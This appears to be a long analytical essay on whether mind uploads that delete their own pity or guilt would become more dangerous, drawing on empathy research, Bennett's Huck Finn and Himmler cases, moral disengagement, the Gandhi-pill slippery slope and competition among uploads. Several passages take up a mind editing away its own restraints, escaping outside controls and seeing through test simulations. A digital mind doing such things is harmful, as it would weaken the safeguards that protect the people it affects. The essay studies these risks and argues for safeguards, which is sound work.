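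For the director, the danger would be overreaction. If a resident died after a contractor made an honest mistake with the heating, the director's grief might lead it to ruin the contractor. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (2017) reports four studies in which more empathic people condemned accidental harm more severely. In *When the killing has been done* (2020), however, participants judged people who had killed someone in various dilemmas, and the more empathic and altruistic participants did not want harsher punishments, though they thought all the killings less appropriate and felt worse about the killers.

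Persson and Savulescu argue that anger at an offender comes from a tendency to repay harm with harm, not from empathy. In their view, empathy for the victim only amplifies this tendency, and empathy for the offender weakens it. The edited director would lose both effects but keep its anger. It might be less likely to ruin the contractor for the dead resident's sake, but if the contractor had insulted or cheated the director itself, it would have no empathy for the contractor to restrain it.

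The third premise also covers only cruelty meant to avenge someone, which leaves out acts such as evicting the sick to save money. Bloom answers such worries by arguing that empathy has little to do with ordinary bad behaviour, and in the talk he says that studies find no connection at all between low empathy and aggression. That overstates the evidence, since the connection is weak but real, as he acknowledges in his 2014 essay.

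### Compassion without shared distress

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from the neuroscientist Tania Singer, the psychologist Olga Klimecki and their colleagues, who have studied whether people can care without suffering. Singer's group began with a single expert, the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard. When he meditated on compassion for people in pain, a scanner did not show activity in the brain areas that usually become active when people think about suffering. Ricard said the state felt warm and made him want to help. When he deliberately shared the pain instead, those areas became active, and he soon found the experience intolerable.

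Ricard had spent decades meditating, so Klimecki, Singer and colleagues tried something similar with beginners. In an experiment published in 2014, women trained first in sharing other people's feelings and later in compassion. After the first stage, films of people suffering upset them more, and so did films of everyday life. After the second, their negative feelings fell back, their positive feelings increased and a different brain network became more active. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who had a day of compassion training helped strangers in a computer game more than people who had trained their memory.

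So people can strengthen concern without strengthening distress, as Bloom's argument requires. The advantage could be large for an upload. A doctor who shares patients' pain can go home at night, but a director running a thousand times faster than a brain could spend a subjective year with the residents' letters in about nine hours. It might burn out and stop caring about anyone. Removing the painful part of its empathy might then protect its concern.

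But these experiments did not remove the women's capacity for distress. Their distress rose during the first stage and fell during the second, and they could presumably still flinch at a stranger's injury. Their compassion might need a little shared distress to get started. Persson and Savulescu cite a remark that Bloom himself quotes from a Buddhist scholar, who says that training lets people move quickly from feeling others' distress to acting with compassion. If distress is normally the first step, a mind without it might feel compassion less often, even if it cared a great deal when it did.

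An upload could also use compassion training instead of the edit. This takes longer, but it leaves the capacity for shared distress in place, so a person who finds they are becoming cold can stop the training.

### Improving empathy instead of removing it

The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that critics like Bloom underestimate how much control people have over their empathy. People seek it out when they want to feel close to someone and avoid it when it would be painful or expensive, so some of its biases reflect what they want. In a 2011 experiment, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found that people felt less for eight suffering children than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for money. On this account, people are insensitive to numbers partly because they are protecting themselves from the cost of helping. The philosopher Gregory Peterson similarly objects that Bloom and Prinz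 treat empathy as a fixed trait. In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, Kauppinen (2013) defends empathy's role in moral judgement, provided people regulate it.

Zaki's point gives reason for hope about people who want to be fair, but less about the director. The director had a financial reason to feel less for the residents, and could do so far more effectively than Cameron and Payne's participants could.

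Persson and Savulescu describe how reason could direct empathy. Someone who expects severe pain this afternoon imagines it vividly and tries hard to avoid it. They hardly worry about the same pain if it is a year away, but they can remind themselves that it will be just as bad and deliberately picture it, as a smoker might picture lung cancer. They can do the same for a stranger who lives far away or whose appearance puts them off. For a large group, they can imagine one member's suffering and remind themselves that the others' suffering is just as real. This won't make anyone perfectly impartial, but it can help. The director could picture a different resident each morning, including some who want to leave.

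Persson and Savulescu also argue that giving up empathy risks giving up the motive to be fair at all. Policies may well be best designed without empathy, but people still need a motive to carry them out when doing so requires sacrifice. The same problem arises when people look after themselves, since it is easy to plan to accept a small pain to avoid a larger one a week later, but harder to follow through when the time comes. Persson and Savulescu think that a person without empathy might not even care about their own future, and they see psychopaths' indifference to punishment as an example. If the director were affected in the same way, removing its pity would also weaken its fear of fines. This is speculative, though, since psychopaths differ from other people in many ways.

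The disagreement with Bloom depends on whether concern needs empathy. Persson and Savulescu's main evidence is that empathy and concern have the same biases, which they explain by saying that empathy produces concern. But the biases might have another common cause, such as attention. We may feel more pain for the person in front of us, and care about them more, just because we notice them. In that case, concern could survive without empathy.

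Persson and Savulescu also define "empathy" slightly differently, as vividly imagining what another person feels rather than actually feeling it. An upload might therefore keep the ability to imagine pain and delete only the hurt. They think imagined pain moves us because it resembles pain we have felt, and nobody knows whether it would still move us if it no longer hurt at all.

### Whether less empathy makes people more impartial

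Bloom hopes that people who rely less on empathy will treat strangers' lives as equal to their neighbours'. Research on sacrificial dilemmas seems at first to support him, because people with less empathy are more willing to kill one person to save several. In *Turning off the empathy switch*, Takamatsu (2018) asked 275 people how they felt about the victims in such dilemmas. Those who felt less concern were more likely to choose the sacrifice.

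Counting lives is part of impartiality, but a person may approve of the sacrifice either because they value all six lives equally or because they don't mind killing people. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave students a set of these dilemmas in 2011, along with personality questionnaires. The students who endorsed the sacrifice more often scored higher on psychopathy, willingness to manipulate others and a sense that life is meaningless. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that they cared more about humanity than the other students did.

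Guy Kahane and colleagues separated the two attitudes in a 2018 questionnaire. One part measures *instrumental harm*, the belief that it can be right to hurt innocent people for a greater good. The other measures *impartial beneficence*, the belief that we should make large sacrifices to help others, however distant. The two were only weakly related among ordinary people. Those who accepted instrumental harm tended to have less empathic concern and more psychopathic traits, while those who endorsed impartial beneficence tended to have more of this concern.

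Deleting concern might therefore make the director more willing to sacrifice residents but no more willing to give up its own profits for strangers. The director might still say it had become more rational.

Kidney donation to strangers provides a real-world test of whether empathy prevents impartiality. People who donate this way are about as impartial as ordinary people get, so if it did, they should have less empathy than others. The neuroscientist Abigail Marsh and colleagues found the opposite. In a 2014 study of 19 donors, the donors' amygdalas were larger on average than other people's and responded more to frightened faces. In later work, brain areas that were active when donors felt pain also responded to a stranger's pain, and did so more strongly than in other people. So the donors seem to have more shared distress as well as more concern.

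*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 such donors with 176 other people and 119 effective altruists, who belong to a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. The effective altruists gave away 15.6% of their income on average, the organ donors 10.5% and the others 3.7%. When helping distant strangers did more good than helping someone close, both altruistic groups viewed it more favourably than other people did. The donors had unusually high empathic concern. The effective altruists did not differ significantly from ordinary people in concern, but they were somewhat worse at recognising emotions in written statements and did better on several tests of reasoning.

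There may thus be more than one way to become impartial, and great empathy is not necessary. But the effective altruists still had roughly normal amounts of concern. People with more empathy did not score significantly worse on any of the seven measures of altruism in any group, and among the effective altruists and the donors, they were more likely to choose the charities that did the most good.

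An exploratory analysis found that among ordinary people with high empathy, better reasoners put more weight on doing the most good, while among those with low empathy, they put less weight on it. This is especially relevant to the director because good reasoning may make a caring person more effective at helping others, but may also make an uncaring person better at finding reasons not to help. Among the effective altruists and the ordinary participants, better reasoners also tended to give away a smaller share of their income, perhaps because they thought harder about what else the money could buy.

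These results are all correlations, and the donors and effective altruists were self-selected. Giving a kidney may also make people see themselves as more caring. Law and colleagues' overall empathy score combined concern with awareness of one's own emotions and a lack of psychopathic traits, so it shows little about shared distress. Still, the results do not support the idea that deleting an upload's concern for others would make it more impartial.

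### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers what happens when a person's feelings and principles conflict. Huck, the boy in Mark Twain's novel, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the free states, Huck feels guilty because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to give Jim up and tells them the man is white. He thinks he has done wrong, blames his own weakness, and never considers that slavery might be wrong.

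Bennett's other main example is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for remaining decent after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together, and said this had made them hard. He assumed that they had felt some pity and had overcome it for what he regarded as a duty. Huck and the generals both felt sympathy that conflicted with terrible principles, but Huck acted on his sympathy and the generals did not.

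The effect of deleting either emotion depends on what the person believes:

| | Delete sympathy | Delete guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Huck | Guilt wins, and he reports Jim | Sympathy wins easily, and he protects Jim |
| An SS officer who thinks killing is his duty | He kills with less reluctance | He may find it easier to spare someone, if he still feels pity |
| An SS officer who suspects that killing is wrong | He loses one reason to refuse | He loses another reason to refuse |

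Huck's case is the strongest one for deleting guilt, but only if we consider that one afternoon alone. Shortly before, Huck had played a cruel trick on Jim, saw how much it had hurt him, made himself apologise, and resolved to play no more mean tricks on him. Without guilt, he might have protected Jim from the slave hunters and kept tormenting him for fun. The edit cannot remove guilt about disobeying a bad rule and leave guilt about hurting a friend unless the mind can already tell which rules are bad.

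"Sympathy" also covers two of the feelings that the director could delete separately. When Huck sets off in the canoe, Jim is overjoyed at being nearly free and calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, so Huck doesn't seem to be sharing any distress. Affection and concern stop Huck from betraying Jim, so an edit that removed only shared distress might have left Jim safe.

Himmler's case shows how little distress can achieve by itself. According to several historians, he was badly shaken when he watched a mass shooting near Minsk in 1941, and afterwards wanted a method of killing that would be easier on the men who carried it out. The search for one contributed to the use of gas vans. He relieved his distress by changing how people died, which would not have been a solution for someone who cared about the victims.

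Even Bloom, who relies heavily on reasoning, accepts a version of Bennett's point. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he says the doctors who experimented on prisoners in concentration camps were intelligent men who talked themselves into doing terrible things, and would have done better to listen to their hearts.

Bennett advises us to test sympathy and principle against each other. Sympathy should sometimes give way, as when a parent has to hold a crying child still for an injection, and principles help us act well when we are tired or when the person in need is hard to like. But if a principle keeps requiring things that sicken us, we should ask whether it is wrong. The director's conflict over the closure order might be of either kind. If the dam is failing, the director's pity is like the parent's. If the director has simply absorbed the view that unprofitable places must close, its pity is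 more like Huck's, and deleting that pity would remove the main sign that the view should be reconsidered.

Bennett adds a third case, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who defended the eternal torment of the damned and apparently felt no pity for them. Bennett judges Edwards's morality to be worse than Himmler's. But Edwards had no power to send anyone to hell, while Himmler helped to murder millions despite whatever pity he felt. So if the standard is serious harm, a lack of sympathy matters most in someone who has both a bad principle and the means to act on it. A powerful upload would have the means, and like Huck, it might be unable to tell that its principle was bad.

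## The argument that an edited upload would be more dangerous

The case against the edit has five premises:

1. An upload could delete its pity or guilt.
2. It would most want to do so when the feeling stood between it and a harmful act.
3. Deleting the feeling would weaken a real restraint.
4. Power would already have weakened the upload's other restraints: law, reputation, fear of retaliation and dependence on other people.
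5. Nothing left in the mind would make up for the loss.

If all five premises are true of an upload, it is likely to do more serious harm after the edit than it would have done with the same power but without the edit. The argument doesn't strictly depend on the premise about power, since an edit could also make a powerless upload slightly nastier, but power explains why the extra harm might be serious.

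### Whether an upload could make the edit

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tries to work out in detail what an economy of uploads would look like. He assumes that people will copy brains before they understand them well, so they could make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an upload, though the set eventually grows to a thousand. Turning down an emotion could plausibly be one of them, since some antidepressants already blunt people's feelings and a program could imitate a drug.

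Removing an upload's conscience would be dangerous if the edit left its competence intact. A crude edit that also wrecked its competence would give people little to fear. Shulman expects some ways of altering a mind to work only on the upload that researchers tested, and others to transfer to unrelated uploads. If a way of removing guilt without harming competence transferred, one reckless company could find it and everyone else could buy it.

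An upload might also lack permission to edit itself, because whoever owns the hardware could lock the settings. The uploads most able to edit themselves would therefore be those that nobody else controls. The first premise is most plausible for these uploads, which are also the ones that most worry proponents of the argument.

### When the feeling is in the way

The director thinks about its pity only when the pity stops it from doing something. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions in a year, and pity changes only 50 of them, each time by holding the director back. Forty of the blocked acts would have hurt the residents, and ten would have helped them, as closing the settlement would if the dam were failing. The director would wish its pity gone on all 50 occasions, even though its pity would have prevented harm on 40 of them.

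The proportions are invented, and they might be reversed for a mind that worries about everything. But a mind wants to edit a feeling when it has the most to gain from believing that the feeling is a mistake. A rule that postponed every edit until the director had made its pending decision would remove much of the temptation.

People already do something similar without any technology. The psychologist Albert Bandura called it *moral disengagement*, in which a person keeps their moral standards but stops applying them to what they are doing. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes several ways of doing this, all of which the director could use. It could tell itself that the closure serves a worthy purpose, call it "consolidation", or compare itself with a rival that evicted ten thousand people at a week's notice. It could say that the lenders had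 insisted, or let a committee decide so that no one person had made the decision. It could also avoid finding out what happened to the residents, or decide that they had brought this on themselves by being stubborn.

Some of these excuses have measurable effects. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, people supervised a group of problem-solvers and could punish mistakes with what they thought were electric shocks. They gave stronger shocks when they decided as a group than when each was personally responsible. They also gave stronger shocks to people the experimenters had described as animal-like.

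In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) asked 799 children near Rome how far they agreed with excuses of this kind. Among the older children, those who accepted more excuses expected to feel slightly less guilt (a correlation of −0.18) and reported more delinquency (0.45). Across the whole group, the excuses most closely tied to delinquency were those that made the harm sound worthy (0.42) and those that blamed or dehumanised the victim (0.39). Excuses that hid the child's own part in the harm were less closely tied to it (0.19). The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so some children may have misbehaved first and found the excuses later.

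This supports the second premise, because it shows how readily people quiet their self-reproach when it gets in the way. It also suggests that an edit might add less danger than it seems to, since a director that wanted to evict people could talk itself into it anyway. But excuses depend on beliefs that facts can upset. Bandura thinks that one photograph of a Vietnamese girl burned by napalm probably did more to turn Americans against the war than countless written reports. An edited director could believe everything such a photograph showed and still feel no self-reproach.

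### Why a caring mind might refuse

A director that cares about the residents has a good reason to keep that concern. It can predict that it would treat them worse after the edit, and it doesn't want that. It would judge the proposal by its current values, just as a loving father would refuse a drug that would make him indifferent to his children, even if he knew he wouldn't miss them afterwards.

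This reply is strong when the edit is large and the mind sees it clearly. It is weaker for shared distress, which feels more like an affliction than a value. It also fails if the director misdescribes the edit to itself. If it has learned to call evictions "consolidation", it could also call the loss of its conscience "calibration". The director might sincerely, and sometimes correctly, believe that it would serve four thousand people better if it stopped crying over one of them.

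The reply also applies only to uploads that care about others. An upload with little concern for others has little reason to refuse the edit, but the edit would also change its conduct less, because it has little concern to remove. The largest increase in danger would come from a conscientious upload that agreed to the edit anyway, perhaps because the edit was small.

### Gandhi and the price of small edits

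In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The person then offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity. The person keeps repeating the offer. Gandhi might plan to stop after five pills, but he would decide whether to take the sixth with only 95% of his original reluctance to kill.

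How many pills he takes depends on how he measures the harm. Suppose the original Gandhi thinks each pill is worse than the last because it brings him closer to killing someone. He would want at least $170,000 for the first pill, $340,000 for the second, and $170,000 more for each pill after that. Suppose also that a Gandhi with 95% of his reluctance asks for 95% of the original's price. The last column shows what happens if each Gandhi treats himself as the starting point, so the next pill always looks like a first pill.

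| Pill | Original Gandhi's price | Price asked by the Gandhi who takes it | His price if he counts from himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $170,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| 5th | $850,000 | $816,000 | $163,200 |
| 6th | $1,020,000 | $969,000 | $161,500 |
| 7th | $1,190,000 | $1,118,600 | $159,800 |
| 50th | $8,500,000 | $4,335,000 | $86,700 |
| 100th | $17,000,000 | $170,000 | $1,700 |

The original Gandhi would have refused $1 million for the sixth pill, but the first five cut his price for it to $969,000, so he takes it. If he still measures how far he has changed from the original, he then refuses the seventh, having taken only one pill more than the original would have accepted. A richer buyer could get him to take more, but would have to pay over $4.3 million for each pill around the halfway point. After that, each pill costs less than the one before, even though the original would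 have considered it worse.

If each successive Gandhi judges the next change against his own current values, the price he demands for it falls from the start and he never refuses. Alexander's own version works this way, since each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he currently is.

People seem to judge what they do next by what they have already done. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped convicts' legs to the chair in a gas chamber and took part in 126 executions. At first he thought about it when he got home, but in the end, he said, "it was just another job." Each execution seems to have made the next one easier, even though he had taken no pill to change how he felt. An upload could get used to its own conduct in the same way, and it could also edit itself.

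The wish to reverse the change would fade along with the reluctance. A Gandhi with half his pacifism would value recovering a little of it half as much as the original Gandhi would. With none left, he would pay nothing to get it back, and if killing were profitable, he would pay to avoid regaining it.

Deleting guilt would also remove one reason to reverse the edit. A director that had deleted only its pity might later feel guilty about that and restore it. A director that had deleted its guilt could still decide that the edit had been a mistake, but only if the edit had damaged something it still wanted, which might not include the residents' welfare.

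Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit himself before he takes the first pill. He could swear to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. An upload could do better by giving someone else the only key to its settings, with instructions to restore the backup on a fixed date. The director plans to turn its pity back up after signing, but the edited director would make that decision. A safe plan would restore the pity whether or not the edited director agreed.

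### Competition between uploads

An upload might also edit itself because its rivals have. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) points out that uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population would grow until they could barely afford the hardware they ran on. Small differences in efficiency would then decide which kinds of mind survived. Bostrom mainly worries that minds capable of love, humour, play and even consciousness might die out, or survive only by permanently suppressing these traits.

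If guilt made uploads less productive, competition could also make it rare, without anyone deciding that a conscience was bad. Shulman thinks that competition could force uploads to adopt changes that raised their productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values, because those that held back could no longer pay for their hardware. If 1% of uploads had no guilt and this let them multiply 2% faster each week than the others, they would make up half the population after about 232 weeks, or four and a half years. With a 10% advantage, it would take about 48 weeks.

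Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of copies of one person, and he expects the winners to tend to be conscientious, agreeable and calm. This is a fair objection to the assumption that competition rewards villains. But conscientiousness, in the psychologists' sense, mainly means being organised and reliable, and a conscientious worker might still deliver eviction notices. Someone can also be agreeable to colleagues and ruthless towards strangers. As in the trust game, partners may reward a mind for keeping its guilt if they can inspect it and refuse to deal with it, but the residents of the settlement can't refuse.

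Competition therefore makes the edit more likely, especially where the victims have no bargaining power. It doesn't affect how dangerous the edited mind would be, since the comparison is between edited and unedited uploads with equal power.

Bostrom argues that in the long run only a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority at the highest level with no outside competitors, could resist this pressure. It could tax some kinds of mind and subsidise others, or ban the creation of agents with "psychopathic tendencies". But because a singleton has no rivals to retaliate against it, creating one to curb the competition could remove one of the last outside restraints on whoever was in charge. Bostrom says a singleton could also be a democratic world government or even a widely shared moral code, and either would be much safer than a single upload in charge.

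### How real the restraint is

In ordinary life the restraint looks modest. Among the children near Rome, expecting to feel guilty correlated at −0.15 with aggression and −0.25 with delinquency, close to the pooled figure from earlier research. Bandura and colleagues also found that guilt was associated with slightly more brooding over grievances, which may cancel some of its benefit. Among prisoners, measuring callousness does little to improve predictions of violence once impulsiveness is known. Most people who lose their conscience late in life do not become violent.

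Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments give better evidence about cause, because Milgram changed one thing at a time. A scientist told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Fewer obeyed to the end as the victim's pain became easier to see and hear. Bandura stresses the often forgotten result that most participants refused when they could see the victim suffer and had to inflict the pain directly. The researchers had not selected kinder people for those conditions, so the same sort of person behaved better when the suffering was harder to ignore.

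These experiments don't isolate pity, because seeing a victim also makes it harder to deny responsibility. Pity and a sense of responsibility may depend on each other to restrain people. Bandura cites a 1970 experiment in which even a strong sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they were doing. The director works from documents, so it is already in much the same position. If the edit made the director indifferent to its mental picture of the woman on the porch, it would remove one of the few ways her suffering could affect the decision.

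The third premise is therefore reasonable for guilt and concern. It is weakest for shared distress alone, which was only a weak predictor in the surveys of who hurts other people.

### What power does to the other restraints

In the earlier example of overlapping restraints, pity, guilt and fear of punishment each stopped a terrible act nine times out of ten, and deleting pity caused nine extra acts per 1,000 occasions. If the upload is too powerful to punish, only pity and guilt restrain it, so deleting pity raises the number of acts from 10 to 100 per 1,000 occasions, an increase of 90. The edit multiplies the risk by ten in both cases, but it causes ten times as many extra acts when the upload can't be punished. A powerful upload can also hurt more people each time.

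Power may also weaken pity and guilt directly. Bandura writes that people with coercive power over others, and few safeguards on its use, come to look down on those they control. One of his examples, the Stanford prison experiment, is poor evidence, because archival research has since shown that the organisers coached the guards. But if he is right and power leaves pity and guilt each stopping the act only half the time, an upload that can't be punished would commit it on 250 occasions in 1,000 without any edit. Deleting pity would only double this to 500, because power would already have weakened pity.

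*3. Uploading* (2023), by the AI safety writer Roger Dearnaley, takes this line of thought further and argues that even the best unedited uploads could not be trusted with greatly superhuman abilities. Having human values doesn't make someone devoted to other people's welfare. Stalin had human desires too, and society needs locks and police because ordinary people look after themselves first. Courts can usually control people of ordinary ability, but they would struggle to control a mind that could outthink all of them. Dearnaley concludes that powerful uploads would need a legal system run by a still more capable AI that cared only about others.

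Much of this argument rests on the record of autocrats, who may be a biased sample of humanity, as Dearnaley admits. People who fight their way to absolute power are probably already worse than average. But the argument doesn't depend on most people becoming tyrants. It would be bad enough if one upload in twenty became a tyrant and could not be removed.

Dearnaley's view is compatible with the claim that the edit makes things worse, since an upload could be dangerous with its guilt intact and more dangerous without it. But the view does change what a sensible government would do first, because a ban on deleting guilt would achieve little if an upload that still felt guilt could rule the world.

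Hanson gives reasons why law might work better on uploads than on people. Archived copies could show what an upload knew and intended. A police copy could search private files, report only the crimes it found, and then cease to exist. Uploads would also agree to occasional tests in simulations that they couldn't tell from reality, so an upload that unexpectedly got a chance to steal a fortune might suspect a test and behave.

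These tools would make the fourth premise false for many uploads, perhaps including the director. They would restrain an edited upload as well as an unedited one, since fear of being in a simulation doesn't require a conscience. But they may not restrain whoever runs the tests and employs the police. Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among uploads, and a ruler who controlled the simulations would know when it wasn't in one.

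### What copying adds

Even one person who refuses to go along with an atrocity can save lives. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, American soldiers killed about 500 Vietnamese villagers. When the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw what was happening, he put his helicopter in the soldiers' line of fire and told his gunner to shoot them if they tried to harm the remaining villagers. He also helped fly about a dozen people to safety. He later explained that the villagers had looked to him for help, and that he had a son at home about the same age as a child he rescued.

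The army included someone like Thompson because its members were different people. Suppose an order needs 100 officials to carry it out, any one of them can stop it by refusing, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%. If they are identical copies in identical circumstances, they will all refuse or all obey, so the chance of a refusal is only 10%.

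An edit makes the difference starker. If it cuts each official's chance of refusing to 1%, a hundred different people would still stop the order about 63% of the time, while a hundred copies would stop it 1% of the time. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they would have different experiences and see different victims. But if an upload edited itself before copying, all its officials would start out lacking the same feeling.

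Copying can also protect people. If the original was someone like Thompson, every copy might refuse. Shulman's idea of replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work would even stop a decent mind from getting used to cruelty. The guard in the gas chamber had 126 executions in which to change, but restoring him each morning to a state saved before the first would prevent that change from building up. If someone saved the state after the hundredth execution, or after the edit, every copy would start out hardened.

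Copying therefore increases the effect of a single decision. A human executive who stifles their conscience changes only their own, and has colleagues who may object. If an upload did the same and its copies made up a police force, the change could affect the whole force, including the officers who might otherwise have arrested it.

### Malevolent rulers and the first uploads

The closest human cases to a powerful edited upload are rulers. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that rulers' personalities matter. They call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have been malevolent in this sense, and each was responsible for millions of deaths. Althaus and Baumann worry that a similar person with access to uploading could rule forever.

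They also warn that the correlation may not be causal, since revolutions and extremist ideologies may explain the atrocities better than the rulers' characters do. Such conditions also help malevolent people gain power, because anyone reluctant to betray and murder rivals is at a disadvantage. Power may have made these men worse. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in rulers who killed millions than in other rulers.

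Althaus and Baumann argue that personality still matters, pointing out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. This is suggestive, but Khrushchev also had colleagues who could remove him, as they did in 1964, so his milder record may owe as much to outside restraints as to a milder character. Althaus and Baumann also cite a study in which American presidents who rated higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. This evidence is a little more systematic but involves few presidents.

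The rulers also had traits that the edit would not create. Hitler, for example, reportedly had film of the hangings of men who had plotted against him shown repeatedly. A merely indifferent upload would do harm when harm was useful, and might stop when it was not. It could still do great harm, and Althaus and Baumann themselves say that indifference and incompetence cause many of the world's worst problems.

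They think the most dangerous people are probably those who score high on Factor 1 of the psychopathy checklist and low on Factor 2, like the callous but self-controlled property developer described earlier. Factor 2 predicted violence better in the prison studies, but people who score high only on Factor 1 may never go to prison. The claim is therefore plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

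Because the first uploads would have great influence over what came next, Althaus and Baumann want someone to screen the candidates for malevolence. They hope for tests that nobody can fake, perhaps based on brain activity, because clever candidates would lie on questionnaires. Even an imperfect test would help. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 candidates are malevolent and that the test is right 90% of the time for both malevolent and decent people. It would pass 891 decent people and 1 malevolent one, cutting the malevolent share from 1% to about 0.1%. It would also reject 99 decent people, which would be unacceptable in a criminal court but matters much less when there are only ten places to fill.

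Screening has a more serious weakness if uploads can edit themselves. A candidate could pass honestly, become an upload, and delete its guilt a year later. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that competition could bring malevolence back even if none of the first uploads had it. Someone would have to keep testing uploads or regularly restore them to the state that passed.

### Three uploads compared

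The last premise is that nothing left in the mind makes up for the loss. Whether this is true depends on what the edit leaves behind, so the answer can differ between uploads, as three hypothetical cases show.

| Upload | Edit | Feelings that remain | Outside restraints | Likely effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement director | Deletes pity, including concern | Guilt, pride | Some: lenders, courts, the press | Higher, unless pity was blocking a rescue |
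| Relief planner | Dulls distress | Concern, guilt | Many: donors, governments, field staff | Possibly lower |
| Ruler | Deletes guilt | Pity, pride | Hardly any | Much higher |

The director would lose its reason to care about the woman on her porch, but guilt could still make it keep its promise to the families. People who moved in later would have less protection because the director had promised them nothing. The guilt might also weaken over time, since some of it probably came from concern for the people the director had let down. Its old habits would help for a while, as they seem to help people who lose moral feelings in adulthood. If the dam were failing, the edit could save lives this year, but the director would be just as indifferent in every later decision.

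The relief planner decides where to send boats, food and medicine after floods. It runs a thousand times faster than a person and reads about drowned children for what feels like years at a time. It reduces its distress without eliminating it, and leaves its concern and guilt unchanged. Its concern gives it reason both to send the boats and to check whether the edit is hurting anyone. If it noticed it had started to neglect people, it would want to reverse the edit.

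This assumes that concern can survive when distress fades, as the compassion training experiments suggest. Hanson's *How Human Are Meditators?* raises a related doubt about the default mode network, a set of brain areas that is active when the mind wanders. Employers might want to trim this network from uploads to make them concentrate, but it also seems to be involved in understanding other people's emotions and in moral reasoning. Hanson notes that meditation, including meditation meant to cultivate kindness, quiets the same network. He asks whether the trimmed uploads would be spiritually advanced or empty shells, since they surely can't be both.

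The answer may depend on whether the change is reversible. A meditator who temporarily quiets the network can still use it when a friend is in trouble, but an upload that had removed it could not. The planner would be wise to quiet its distress only during floods.

The ruler governs thirty million people through a police force made of its own copies. It keeps its pity, so it may seem the kindest of the three to people who meet it. But pity works best for people the ruler can see or vividly imagine, and it will never picture most of its subjects. Guilt can apply more widely, because someone can feel guilty about breaking an oath or jailing an innocent person they have never seen. Without guilt, the ruler could weep over a prisoner's letter and pardon him, then order the next five thousand arrests.

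Nothing outside the ruler makes up for its missing guilt. No court can convict it and no rival can retaliate. If it deleted its guilt before copying itself to make the police, no officer will feel guilty about obeying. It also has the least reason to reverse the edit. All five premises apply to the ruler, with one exception. If it belongs to a murderous movement and feels guilty whenever it spares an enemy, deleting its guilt might save lives.

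Greater power should also make an upload more cautious about edits that look helpful. Suppose that dulling the planner's distress would save 120 lives a decade by preventing burnout and delay, and that the planner has a 1 in 10,000 chance per decade of doing something that kills 100,000 people. The edit would save lives on balance as long as that chance stayed below 13 in 10,000. For a ruler who could kill ten million people, an increase in risk of just 12 in a million would cancel the same saving. No test on a few hundred copies could detect so small a change, so the ruler would need far better evidence than the planner to justify the same edit.
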